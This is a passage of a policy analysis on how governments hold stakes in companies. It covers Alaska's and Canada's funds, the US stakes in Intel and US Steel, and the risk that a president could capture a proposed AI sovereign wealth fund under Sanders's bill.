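In December 2021 the trustees voted five to one to dismiss the fund's chief executive, Angela Rodell, although the fund had just had one of its best years. Two of the five who voted to dismiss her were members of Dunleavy's cabinet. Rodell had warned against withdrawing more than the legal limit, while Dunleavy had proposed exceeding it, partly to pay larger dividends. She called her dismissal political retribution. An investigation commissioned by legislators found no evidence that Dunleavy had ordered it, but 1MDB showed that a board may do what a leader wants without being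 ordered to.

Legislators held hearings, but voters re-elected Dunleavy 11 months later, a few weeks after the state began paying a record $3,284 to each resident. Nobody can tell from one election what voters thought of Rodell's dismissal. But the dispute shows a weakness in the case for dividends: a manager who protects the fund's savings may have to oppose the larger cheques that voters want now.

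If an AI fund paid a dividend, voters would notice a missing payment at once, but few would notice a change in how the fund voted its shares. The dividend might therefore protect the public's money fairly well but do almost nothing to protect its control rights.

### How Canada separated pensions from the budget

The Canada Pension Plan has collected compulsory contributions from workers and employers since 1966. For its first three decades it lent most of its surplus to the provinces at the federal government's low interest rate. In 1997 Parliament created a board, now known as CPP Investments, to invest the money in financial markets instead. The board had C$863.6 billion in net assets at the end of June 2026, according to CPP Investments (2026).

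The law keeps these assets separate from the government's finances, so a finance minister can't use them to cover a deficit. It also requires the board to seek the highest return it can without undue risk of loss. The board appoints the chief executive and sets investment policy without needing a minister's approval.

The federal cabinet appoints the 12 directors on the finance minister's recommendation. The minister must first consult the provinces, and can set up a committee of federal and provincial representatives to suggest names. The law bars serving politicians and civil servants from the board. The Hoover Institution describes the process as independent and designed to favour expertise over party ties. But directors serve terms of up to three years, so a government that lasts four years can fill every seat without the provinces' consent.

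### Which provinces can block a change

Changing the fund's governing law is much harder than changing its directors. Under section 114 of the *Canada Pension Plan*, an amendment passed by Parliament takes effect only if at least two thirds of the provinces consent, and those provinces must contain at least two thirds of the population of all the provinces counted under the rule. This applies to changes to benefits, contributions and the law that governs the investment board.

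At least seven of Canada's ten provinces must agree, a witness told a parliamentary committee in 2016 (openparliament.ca). Quebec counts even though it runs its own pension plan. Provincial cabinets give the consent, so no provincial legislature has to vote.

Suppose Ottawa wanted to let ministers choose the fund's investments. Using approximate shares of the population, different groups of provinces could respond like this:

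| Provinces that refuse | Share of population | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario alone | 39% | Blocked: the other nine have only 61% |
| Quebec and British Columbia | 36% | Blocked: the other eight have only 64% |
| British Columbia, Alberta and Saskatchewan | 29% | Passes: seven provinces with 71% agree |
| Nova Scotia, New Brunswick, Newfoundland and Labrador, Prince Edward Island | Under 7% | Blocked: only six provinces agree |

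Ontario can therefore stop a change by itself, and so can four small provinces together. Different parties usually govern different provinces, so even a prime minister whose party controls Parliament would have to win over several premiers from rival parties.

The plan can still change under the consent rule, and enough provinces agreed to larger pensions and higher contributions after 2016. But the provinces could also agree on something harmful, so shared consent is a poor defence against a temptation that all the governments share, even though it protects well against one ambitious leader. Premiers like investment in their own regions, and for three decades their governments got cheap loans from the plan.

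Canada's consent rule also has a weaker legal basis than Alaska's protection, because it is part of an ordinary federal statute. The list of subjects that need provincial consent does not include the rule itself, so a federal majority might try to repeal the rule first and then change the listed subjects without consent. The provinces would argue that the repeal indirectly changed everything on the list, and the courts would have to decide. In 1991 Canada's Supreme Court let the federal government limit payments under a cost-sharing agreement without the provinces' consent.

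### Steering investment without changing the law

Until 2005, Canadian pension funds could invest no more than 30% of their assets abroad. Since then, the share of the Canada Pension Plan fund's assets held in Canada has fallen from 74% to 12%, according to the Canadian Shield Institute's *CPPIB Report Card*. Investing mostly abroad spreads risk and, as in Norway, gives politicians fewer local favours to ask for. It also annoys Canadians who want their savings to help their own economy.

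*Worth It* (2026), by the Canadian Shield Institute, a group that favours more domestic investment, describes the campaign to bring pension money back to Canada. In 2024, more than 90 business leaders asked the government to change the rules. The government chose incentives instead, offering to invest in AI data centres alongside pension funds that put in two dollars for each public dollar. It also moved to scrap a rule that barred pension funds from holding more than 30% of the votes in a Canadian company. Scrapping the rule would make domestic deals easier, but it would also let a captured fund control the companies it owned.

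In September 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney held an investment summit in Toronto that CPP Investments co-hosted. At the summit, CPP Investments and Brookfield Asset Management, a Canadian investment firm, launched the Maple Fund to invest in Canadian infrastructure and industry. Each will contribute up to C$25 billion over five years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CPP Investments and Brookfield launch $50B fund* (2026). That amount is almost 3% of the pension fund's assets.

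The board's chief executive, John Graham, said Canada's new ambition was creating compelling opportunities, and he may be right. But the Canadian Shield Institute, which wanted more such investment, said the country's pension funds were "taking signals from the prevailing mood in Ottawa". Carney also chaired Brookfield until January 2025. His holdings are in a blind trust, and nobody has shown that he arranged the deal. Still, outsiders should be able to check connections like this.

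The institute wants a law requiring the largest pension funds to put 3% of their assets into growing Canadian companies. Its paper *Canada's Pension Funds Are Not Normal* (2026) argues that the duty to maximise returns is a government mandate, so a government may change it. The columnist Andrew Coyne called the proposal a "really really really bad idea". A new legal duty for CPP Investments would probably need the consent of seven provinces, whereas the Maple Fund needed none.

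### Alberta's threat to leave

A province can leave the Canada Pension Plan without the others' consent by giving three years' notice, and it can take a share of the assets to a pension plan of its own. Alberta has about an eighth of Canada's people, but in 2023 its government published a report claiming 53% of the fund, or C$334 billion by 2027.

The law's formula for dividing the assets can be read in several ways. Chouiekh (2026) reports in *Flaws in CPP legislation have left billions of dollars at stake* that the economist Trevor Tombe estimates Alberta's share at 20–25%, and that Canada's chief actuary, who reviews the plan's finances, broadly supports his reading. If Alberta left the plan, workers and employers elsewhere, except in Quebec, might need to contribute about half a percentage point more.

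Alberta law requires a referendum before the province can leave the Canada Pension Plan (CPP). Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Only 1 in 10 Albertans say yes to leaving CPP* shows little support for the idea, and Premier Danielle Smith said in 2025 that she saw no appetite for a vote. A panel she led nevertheless recommended a referendum that December. Mohamed's *Smith says Alberta 'may have to go to the courts'* (2026) reports that she said in January 2026 that Alberta might have to go to court to find out how much it would receive if it left. In October about 75% of Albertans voted to stay in Canada, but that referendum did not settle the pension question.

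A member of the federal parliament has proposed requiring two thirds of the provinces to approve any province's departure from the Canada Pension Plan (openparliament.ca, *An Act to amend the Canada Pension Plan*, 2025). This would protect the remaining members' savings, but it would trap a province in a fund that a federal government had captured. It would also weaken the threat of leaving, which gives provinces some power to prevent such a capture.

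### What an executive can still do

| | Alaska | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| What the lock protects | The principal | The plan's main rules and the investment board's governing law |
| Who can open it | Two thirds of each house and a majority of voters | Parliament and seven provinces with two thirds of the population |
| What remains exposed | The earnings and the dividend | A departing province's share of the assets |
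| What the executive can do | Cut the dividend and appoint the trustees | Appoint directors after consultation and press for domestic investment |

Alaska's constitutional lock is better at keeping money in a fund, while Canada's consent rule is better at protecting the rules for managing it, including the duty to seek returns. Both leave the power of appointment, which a would-be autocrat would want most, largely to the executive. Canada's rule would protect a fund better if it also covered the choice of directors, for example by letting the provinces fill some board seats.

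Copying Alaska's lock too literally could make an AI fund more dangerous. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's money, not any particular investment, so the trustees can sell one company's shares and buy another's. A federal law that barred an AI fund from ever selling its shares would stop a president from spending them, but it would also give a president who controlled the trustees permanent votes in the same companies. Congress could instead require the fund to save the proceeds of any sale and leave later governments free to sell the shares or give up their votes.

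## The company stakes Washington already holds

The United States has no national fund like Norway's, although President Trump signed an order in February 2025 calling for one. The order gave the Treasury and Commerce secretaries 90 days to propose how to finance and govern the fund. *AI*, a commentary from the American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes public stakes, notes that if OpenAI gave the government shares, Congress would have to create a fund, choose an agency to hold them and set rules for selling them.

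The administration instead began acquiring stakes one company at a time. In July 2026, Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said they were "like a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund" (Ehsan 2026, *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*). Agencies that answer to the president hold these stakes directly, without independent trustees.

### How the government got a tenth of Intel

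Intel, one of the largest American chipmakers, was struggling in 2025. The Biden administration had awarded it billions of dollars under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, but the government had not yet paid most of the money. On August 7, Trump called Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, "highly conflicted" and demanded that he resign (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump accuses Intel CEO of being ‘highly conflicted,’ demands resignation*). Tan met Trump four days later. On August 22, Intel agreed to give the Commerce Department about 10% of its shares in return for the grants.

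*‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes the pressure on Intel's board, based on court papers that WIRED obtained. David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, warned Intel's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", because Trump expected to announce the deal that Friday. Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said refusing would have consequences he could not predict. He also told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. The directors recorded that the terms were not attractive, but approved the deal two days later.

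Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, has sued the directors and the Commerce Department, alleging that the board "caved to the government's extortion". Intel's lawyers say the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. A judge will hear the case on December 10, 2026.

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the company's report of the deal to investors, gives its defence some support. The government agreed to speed up $5.7 billion in grants and release Intel from most of the obligations attached to them. It would pay another $3.2 billion as Intel carried out a separate programme to make secure chips. But the government had already awarded Intel all the money it used to pay for the shares.

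### What the Intel shares let the government do

The government agreed to take 433.3 million Intel shares at an average price of $20.47, below the market price. The shares were worth about $61 billion when Intel's stock peaked in June 2026 and about $24 billion on November 6, according to Phillips (2026), *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*. The November value is still 2.75 times what the government paid. Intel stopped paying dividends in 2024, so the stake brings in no cash unless the government sells shares.

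The government's Intel shares carry votes, although Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said before the deal that they would not (Liedtke, 2025, *Trump in talks for government to take 10% stake in Intel*). The Commerce Department must normally use those votes to support the board's nominees and proposals, which stops a president from using them to remove directors who displease him.

The rule also protects the directors from other shareholders. If every shareholder votes and the government's 10% backs the board, a challenger needs more than 55% of the remaining votes to win. Directors who owe some of their job security to the government have a reason to stay on good terms with it. The Commerce Department can also vote as it likes on any proposal that would seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. For example, if shareholders proposed that Intel give up military work, the department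 could vote against the proposal even if the board supported it.

The deal also includes a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a fixed price. If Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, the government can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. At November's price of $56.28, the government would gain about $8.7 billion, largely at the expense of other shareholders. The warrant makes it expensive for Intel to sell the business, although the government can't forbid a sale.

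The Commerce Department could not sell its shares for the first year, and can now sell them only through offerings that banks market to many investors. This rule prevents a president from privately selling the whole stake to a friend, so it would be useful for an AI stake too.

### A golden share with Trump's name in the charter

The government's golden share in US Steel gives it no claim on profits but more direct control than it has at Intel. Trump made the share a condition of approving the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel, which closed in June 2025. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'* lists decisions that need his written consent, including changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh, cutting planned investment, closing plants before agreed dates, and buying American competitors. Any such decision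 made without his consent has no legal force.

The charter names "Donald J. Trump", as Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* points out. Trump, or someone he designates, holds the powers while he is president. Under the company's filings, the Treasury and Commerce departments take over when anyone else is president, as PublicSource, a Pittsburgh news site, reported. Trump therefore can't keep the veto after leaving office. The filings differ from Trump's statement that future presidents would have the same authority, which The Deep Dive's *Trump Admin OKs US Steel Buyout* reported.

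A later president could still pressure the two departments, because presidents can dismiss cabinet secretaries. But that president would need a secretary's cooperation, while Trump can act alone, as Erdoğan can at Turkey's wealth fund.

In September 2025, Trump used the golden share to stop US Steel from closing its plant in Granite City, Illinois (Paoli 2025). Workers and the town had good reason to welcome this, but it also showed that a president could overrule a company's business decision within months of getting a veto, without a vote in Congress or a hearing.

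That November, Trump (2025) wrote in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* that "I, President Donald J. Trump, hold" the golden share. He authorised William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise its vetoes. The share also lets him appoint one director, and he chose David Shapiro, chief counsel of a Commerce Department investment office. Shapiro has the same name as the lawyer who called Intel. Kimmitt and Shapiro serve only while they work for the government, "unless I direct otherwise". Neither has a fixed term to defend in court, unlike Lisa Cook, who has a 14-year term at the Fed.

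| | Intel | US Steel |
|---|---|---|
| Cash-flow rights | Shares worth about $24 billion in November 2026 | None |
| Votes and vetoes | About 10% of votes, normally cast with the board | Veto over listed decisions |
| Directors | None | One |
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Trump or his designee; Treasury and Commerce under other presidents |

### Forty companies and no official list

The government publishes no complete list of its stakes, so outsiders count them. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted 40 companies in October 2026, according to Ehsan. The Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, counted 43 deals, including investments by the Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency that finances projects abroad. The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* excludes those investments because Congress expressly authorised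 the agency in 2018 to buy minority stakes. Both counts include deals that are not yet final.

Hillman (2026), in *Washington’s Growing Portfolio*, put the announced investments at $27.6 billion by the end of July. The Commerce Department had taken part in 24 of the 37 deals counted by then. Besides Intel and US Steel, the stakes include:

- **MP Materials**, a rare earths producer. The Pentagon agreed in July 2025 to buy $400 million of preferred shares, which pay a 7% dividend and can become ordinary shares.
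- **GlobalFoundries**, a chipmaker. The Commerce Department's holding will rise from about 3% to about 7% under a plan in which Japan finances two new factories.
- **Helion and Commonwealth Fusion Systems**, which are developing fusion power. The Commerce Department would take small non-voting stakes in return for research money.
- **A company seeking Venezuelan oil business.** The government obtained 35% of it, according to 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting.

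The Pentagon also has a new stake resembling a golden share in a tungsten company, according to *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals* (Smitson, 2026).

The administration has used several existing laws to acquire its stakes. American Action Forum lists the CHIPS Act and the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents support industries needed for defence, as well as the conversion of government loans into shares. According to a contract Intel published, its original grant was an "other transaction", a kind of agreement that avoids many of the usual rules for federal contracts and grants. Congress had allowed agencies to spend money on these industries, but it is less clear that it meant them to demand shares in return.

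Intel warned investors that a court or a later government might decide the deal was unauthorised. Paisner's lawsuit could test this, because Justia's record of the court filings, *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026), classifies it as a challenge to a federal agency's decision. But the government and Intel have both asked the judge to dismiss the case, so it may end without a ruling on whether the CHIPS Act allowed the deal.

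### The Senate's plan for a Pentagon equity account

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to set clearer rules for the Pentagon's investments. Its version of the annual defence bill provided for a dedicated equity account. The bill would also limit direct investments, create an oversight board and require briefings, according to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026).

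An account with its own rules would help Congress see what the Pentagon was buying. If Congress also had to refill the account each year, it could stop the purchases by refusing. But giving the Pentagon clear legal authority would also protect it from lawsuits like Paisner's. An oversight board would add little if the president or the defence secretary chose all its members. Turkey's president, for example, chooses the specialists who review the audit of the country's wealth fund.

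The committee's safeguards were not yet law that autumn. On October 6, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still lobbying the armed services committees of both chambers with its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). POGO, a group that monitors federal spending, has described the bill as "almost done". The House and Senate still had to agree on a final text, and either could drop the account or weaken the rules around it.

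### Has Washington favoured its own companies?

The change in Intel's treatment looks suspicious. Trump demanded that Intel's CEO, Lip-Bu Tan, resign, but was promoting the company within weeks of Tan's visit to the White House. Trump has since hosted technology leaders whose companies could become Intel customers, according to Modern Diplomacy's *How Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Won Trump’s Backing* (2025). Some foreign chipmakers fear that the stake will tilt the market in Intel's favour. A Commerce Department official replied that the investment gave Intel a chance to succeed but did not guarantee that it would.

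Investors also followed the government. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, announced a $2 billion investment the same week as the deal, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, later invested $5 billion. Either might have wanted to please Trump, but both also had commercial reasons to invest. SoftBank's founder had known Tan for years, and Nvidia's stake was worth about $12 billion in November 2026.

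Intel's share price is weak evidence of favouritism. Phillips notes that two other chip companies, Arm and Marvell, also reached record prices in June and had lost more than half their value by November. Intel's rise and fall therefore probably reflected investors' changing hopes for AI more than help from its largest shareholders. A better test would be whether agencies gave Intel contracts, licences or tariff relief that they refused to similar companies, but outsiders would need far more information to check this.

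Disclosure has been patchy. Intel described its deal to investors within three days because securities law required it to. But the public learned about Shapiro's warnings more than a year later, and only because a shareholder sued. When Nippon Steel bought US Steel, the steelworkers' union said it still did not know key parts of the security agreement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor Relations* (2025). Several of the newer stakes are in private companies, which usually disclose less than listed ones.

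Congress has mostly asked questions after the deals were announced. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), a senator complained to Lutnick that Trump had bought into Intel without conditions to benefit workers and taxpayers. Such conditions might make the investment fairer, but they would also give the Commerce Department more ways to pressure the company. If Congress wants conditions, it would be safer to write them into law than to let the department negotiate them case by case.

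### The arguments for and against public stakes

The simplest argument for the stakes is that taxpayers deserve something for their money. Lutnick says taking shares is a better deal than "just giving grants away". If Intel had received the same grants without giving up shares, its other investors would have kept all the gains.

Wilkins and Tucker think the real question is whether the public will have a say in how a handful of companies change work and public debate. They point out that governments across Europe and Asia own shares in important companies, such as the carmakers Volkswagen and Renault, and that these shareholdings can help keep jobs at home. But they also criticise Trump for acquiring his stakes with little or no public debate. Their argument therefore supports public ownership more than it supports how this administration has pursued it.

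Critics at Cato think the harm has already begun. *Will Anyone Stop America's Creeping Socialism?* (Lincicome, 2026) lists wasted capital, politicised business decisions, preferential treatment, coercion and corruption. The evidence from Intel and US Steel is strongest for coercion and politicised business decisions. It does not show that Trump has used either stake to silence an opponent or enrich an ally.

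American Action Forum also argues that a government with directors at every leading AI company could lead those companies to stop competing, even if it sent a different person to each. For a similar reason, American law generally forbids the same person from being a director of two competing companies. The government already owns parts of Intel and GlobalFoundries, which both make chips for other companies, although it has no director at Intel.

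The voting rules at Intel would not have prevented what critics call extortion, because Trump and Shapiro applied the pressure before the government owned any shares. They could pressure Intel because the administration controlled grants it needed and had influence over its customers. An AI company that depends on federal contracts could face the same pressure to hand over a stake, even if the law made that stake non-voting. Requiring Congress to approve each new stake would help more, especially if the company also had to publish its communications with the government about the deal.

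Trump's successors may not want to give up the stakes. DeHaven (2026), in *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40*, describes Democratic proposals for a permanent federal body to manage such investments, and quotes Daleep Singh, a former Biden adviser, saying that industrial policy is "here to stay". A permanent body could have the trustees, audits and public records that the present stakes lack. But if Congress just moved the shares into a new agency whose head the president could dismiss, each president would still control them.

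## The AI wealth funds proposed in 2026

Sanders, OpenAI and the Trump administration have each proposed or discussed a way for the public to own part of the AI industry. Only Sanders has published rules for running such a fund, so it is easiest to judge whether his plan could stop a determined president from seizing the public's stakes.

### Offers, talks and a bill

OpenAI's April policy paper described a fund that could hold "diversified, long-term assets", including shares in AI developers and in companies that use AI. It would pay the returns directly to citizens, according to the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper. OpenAI said it wanted to start a conversation, and by June it had received more than 400 responses. The 5% stake that Altman later floated would be a donation, but the Free Press Journal reported that nobody had agreed final terms.

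Lichtenberg recounts that Altman had privately pitched a government stake to officials well before Sanders announced his plan, and later discussed the idea with Sanders. Executives have a good reason to offer the government 5% of their company if they fear losing half of it. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said he had spent six months warning other technology executives that the government would nationalise them.

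Trump called public ownership "a partnership in this revolution", but members of his cabinet favored different ways to arrange it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted to put AI shares into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*, which cites Semafor's reporting, says they had made no decision. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), published on August 28, found that the White House had released no details as of July.

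Anthropic's position is less clear. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that the company was "sitting it out". But *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a summary of the Sanders bill, quotes Anthropic as proposing "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI". Both can be true, since a company can suggest a policy for governments to consider without offering its own shares.

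Sanders introduced his bill, S. 4825, on June 18. In mid-August the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) listed him as its only sponsor and showed no action since its referral to the Senate Finance Committee. Mollenkamp, in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, thought it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, although a senator could reintroduce it. The Congressional Research Service warns that companies or their shareholders might challenge it in court. Sanders calls the transfer of shares a tax, but challengers could argue that it seizes property, which the Constitution allows only with compensation.

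### How half the shares could become full control

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing equipment, large AI models or advanced robotics, so it would reach many chipmakers and cloud providers as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would issue new shares to the fund until the fund owned 50% of every class. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and an investor's 10% stake would fall to 5%.

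The words "every class" matter because many founders keep control through shares with extra votes. Suppose a company has 90 million ordinary shares with one vote each, and its founder holds 10 million special shares with ten votes each. The founder has 100 million of the 190 million votes, or 53%. After the transfer there are 380 million votes, and the fund has half of them while the founder has 26%.

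With exactly half the votes, the fund would usually have a majority of the votes cast, because some shareholders never vote. Most American companies elect directors in a way that lets such a majority fill every seat. The bill also requires the fund to elect as many directors as its shares entitle it to. Read literally, this could require the fund to take over the whole board.

Even if everyone voted, ordinary share buybacks could give the fund a majority. Technology companies often pay staff in shares and then buy back other shares to keep the total from growing. Suppose a company had 200 million shares, half of them owned by the fund. If it issued 2 million shares to its staff, the bill would require it to issue another 2 million to the fund. If it then bought back 4 million from private investors, the total would return to 200 million, and the fund would own 102 million, or 51%.

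The penalty for underpaying the tax would raise the fund's holding to roughly 60%. The Treasury collects the tax, so a president who wanted outright control of a company could press the Treasury to find an underpayment. The company could contest the finding in court, but it would have to bargain with the government in the meantime.

Officials who answer to the president would also influence which companies the bill covers and how harshly it treats them. The Treasury and Commerce secretaries would adjust how large an AI model must be to count under the bill. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to split them, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce the deadline. Since June 2026, presidents have been able to dismiss FTC commissioners at will. A president could therefore press the FTC to be strict with a critic and to let a friendly company split only on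 paper.

### Who would choose the seven commissioners

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would manage the fund and vote its shares. With the Senate's consent, the president would appoint seven commissioners from lists that two congressional leaders supply.

| Seat | Who supplies the list |
|---|---|
| Chair | Senate majority leader |
| Labour representative | Senate majority leader |
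| AI expert | Senate majority leader |
| Public safety or national security representative | Senate majority leader |
| Vice-chair | Speaker of the House |
| Fund management expert | Speaker of the House |
| Privacy expert | Speaker of the House |

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office describes the candidates as "bipartisan", but the bill gives the minority party no list of its own. For five of the seats, the leader must consult the senior member of each party on the relevant committee but can ignore their advice. The bill doesn't specify how many names a list must contain, so a leader could submit a single name.

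No more than four commissioners may belong to the same party, but the other three could be independents who support the president. Party membership is also a poor measure of loyalty, as Trump's own appointees at the Fed showed.

Commissioners serve five-year terms, and the bill does not stagger them. The president has 30 days after receiving each list to nominate someone. If one party won the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2028 and passed the bill in 2029, all seven commissioners could be in office by the end of that year with a cooperative Senate. Their terms would all end in late 2034. A president who took office in January 2033 would have to wait almost two years, and could then fill every seat at once. Someone who replaces a commissioner early serves only the rest of the term, so the terms would still end together.

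That president would choose the whole commission in a single four-year term, but only two of the Fed's seven governors. The bill also doesn't let commissioners stay in office until they are replaced, so seats would stay empty if a leader withheld a list or the Senate refused to vote. Because the bill sets no quorum, courts would have to decide how few commissioners could vote half the AI industry's shares.

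The bill's rules on conflicts of interest are stricter. Commissioners may not own shares in the companies they oversee, have worked for one in the previous two years, or take a job with one for five years after leaving. These rules are good protections against capture by the industry, but nothing in the bill bars a party official, a donor or the president's brother from becoming a commissioner. Even a serving White House aide might qualify, because the clause on pay refers to commissioners who are not federal employees, which implies that some could be. Norway and Canada bar ministers from the boards that run their funds.

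### What a loyal commission could do

The chair could hire and fire staff outside civil service law. The chair would need the other commissioners' approval to appoint an executive director, but not to dismiss one. Federal agencies could lend employees to the commission free of charge. A president with a loyal chair could therefore replace the analysts who advise on votes and bring in people from other departments, even if several commissioners objected.

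The directors the commission puts on company boards would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Nobody could sue them for advancing these goals at shareholders' expense. An honest director may need that protection, because shareholders might otherwise sue over a delay in releasing a profitable but dangerous model.

The same protection would help a dishonest director. If protests were spreading before an election, the fund's directors might propose, on the grounds of public safety, that a company's AI system stop helping people organise them. The other shareholders could still sue if they had evidence that safety was a pretext, but they couldn't win by showing that the decision cost them money. The protection also covers decisions by the full board, so a private director who went along with the proposal would have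 less to fear.

A long list of goals makes misuse hard to catch. Canada's pension managers must seek returns, so an outsider can ask why they bought a bad investment. A commissioner with five goals that often conflict can defend almost any vote by pointing to one of them.

American Action Forum worries that a government shareholder could weaken competition. The bill tries to prevent this by forbidding the commission to vote in ways that coordinate the conduct of rival companies. Replacing one company's chief executive as a political favour would probably not break this rule. A vote to make every leading developer delay dangerous research might break it, because the delay would affect how they compete. The bill could therefore make it harder for the public to slow AI down, which Sanders says it must be able to do.

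Outsiders would learn about misuse slowly. The commission would publish its votes at least once a quarter, so it could vote to replace a board in early January and disclose the vote at the end of March. Norway's oil fund, by contrast, announces its votes five days before a shareholder meeting.

Directors make most of the important decisions between those meetings, but the bill's requirement to report on them appears to contain a mistake. It calls for an annual report on the actions of "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company, while another clause bars anyone on such a board from being a commissioner. Read literally, the two clauses mean the report would not have to cover anyone, including the fund's actual directors. A short amendment could fix this. Congress would also need to add a requirement to record contacts between the White House and the commission.

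### Cash from companies that pay no dividends

Sanders's office says the fund could start by paying more than $1,000 a year to everyone in America. According to the bill's summary, the fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, but the bill only authorises Congress to appropriate that money. Each payment would therefore need a vote, as Alaska's dividend does. This would stop a president from spending the money alone, but one whose party controls Congress could still time a large payment for an election.

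The source of the cash is also unclear. To collect $350 billion a year in dividends on half the shares, the fund would need the companies to pay $700 billion to all their shareholders. By comparison, Lichtenberg put Anthropic's annualised revenue at almost $47 billion in May 2026, and OpenAI expected to lose money that year. The bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares, but it doesn't forbid the commission from selling them.

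The power to sell shares is useful because it lets a later government give up control. But the bill has no rules about buyers or prices, so a captured commission could sell a large block of voting shares to the president's friends and describe the sale as good for solvency. Limits on sales like those in the Intel deal would prevent this.

The Treasury secretary would set the value of shares that don't trade on a market. Adding $1 trillion to their value on paper would raise the limit on that year's payments by $50 billion. Congress would still have to approve the spending, but a generous valuation would make a large payment look affordable.

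The commission would pay its costs from the fund, so, like the Fed, it would not have to fear Congress cutting its budget. The bill limits individual salaries but not total spending. If costs came to just 0.1% of a $7 trillion fund, the commission would spend $7 billion a year on staff, consultants and contracts.

Sanders's office adds that if AI companies lost value, the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the fund would own half of each company and so would bear half of any fall in value. People who had come to rely on the payments would then get less. Fortune (2026) raises the same problem for public stakes in general.

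### Is voting shares an executive power?

The bill lets a president remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". FTC commissioners had the same protection until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, 11 days after Sanders introduced his bill. That ruling covers officials who exercise executive power, so whether the bill's commissioners are protected depends on whether voting the public's shares counts as executive power.

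The commission's defenders could argue that it would act as an owner. It would not make rules, judge cases or sue companies, which are the powers the Supreme Court relied on in the FTC's case. The Treasury would collect the shares and write the regulations, and the commission would vote the shares as a pension fund does. The Court also said that not every office Congress creates comes with executive power, and mentioned Georgetown University and the Boy Scouts as bodies Congress has chartered.

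A president's lawyers could answer that no law gives pension funds half of an industry or orders them to pursue public safety at the expense of other shareholders. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court considers an agency to be exercising executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties. The commission's place inside the Treasury, a department the president runs, wouldn't help its case.

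They could also cite *Springer v. Philippine Islands* (1928). The legislature of the Philippines, then an American territory, had given the votes attached to the government's shares in several companies to committees of the governor-general and two legislative leaders. The Supreme Court ruled that choosing directors for a business in which the government has an interest is an executive act, which legislators may not perform. The case did not decide whether an executive official who votes such shares can be protected from dismissal. But after *Slaughter*, a court that followed *Springer* could easily rule that the official cannot.

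The president probably has the better argument. The commission would look more like an ordinary owner if Congress moved it out of the Treasury and told it to seek only financial returns. But then it could no longer put safety or workers before profit, which is the main reason Sanders wants voting shares.

A court might also strike down the lists. The Constitution gives presidents the power to nominate senior officials, and a list with a single name would come close to letting a congressional leader make the appointment. Without the lists, the president could nominate anyone who met the bill's other requirements.

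### Whether the Fed's exception could stretch

The Fed's governors kept their protection from being fired without cause in *Trump v. Cook* because of the precedent of the First Bank of the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that courts may now look for founding-era parallels when other agencies claim independence.

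An AI fund has a better historical parallel than most agencies do. When Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States, it accepted that the government could own shares in an important company without the president controlling it.

However, that precedent would not protect Sanders's commissioners. The First Bank's independent officials were directors chosen by private shareholders, while the commissioners would hold the government's shares and use them to choose directors. The precedent might help Congress defend a fund that let private investors choose the directors, but that fund would give the public no control.

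The Court also tied its exception to monetary policy, which an AI fund would not set, so the exception would probably not cover a new commission. A president's opponents could point out that a sudden purge at a $7 trillion fund might frighten investors, as Justice Brett Kavanaugh feared a purge at the Fed would. But Kavanaugh was defending a long-settled arrangement, and the commission would be new.

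If the president dismissed a commissioner, she would probably lose the job at once. To stay in office during a lawsuit, as Cook has, she would usually have to show that she was likely to win.

If judges struck down only the commissioners' protection against dismissal, the rest of the bill could remain in force. A president's power over the commission would then depend much less on Congress. The bill has no fallback, such as removing the votes from the fund's shares if the commissioners lose their independence.

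| Chambers the president's party controls | Seats its leaders supply lists for | If commissioners have protection | If the president can dismiss them at will |
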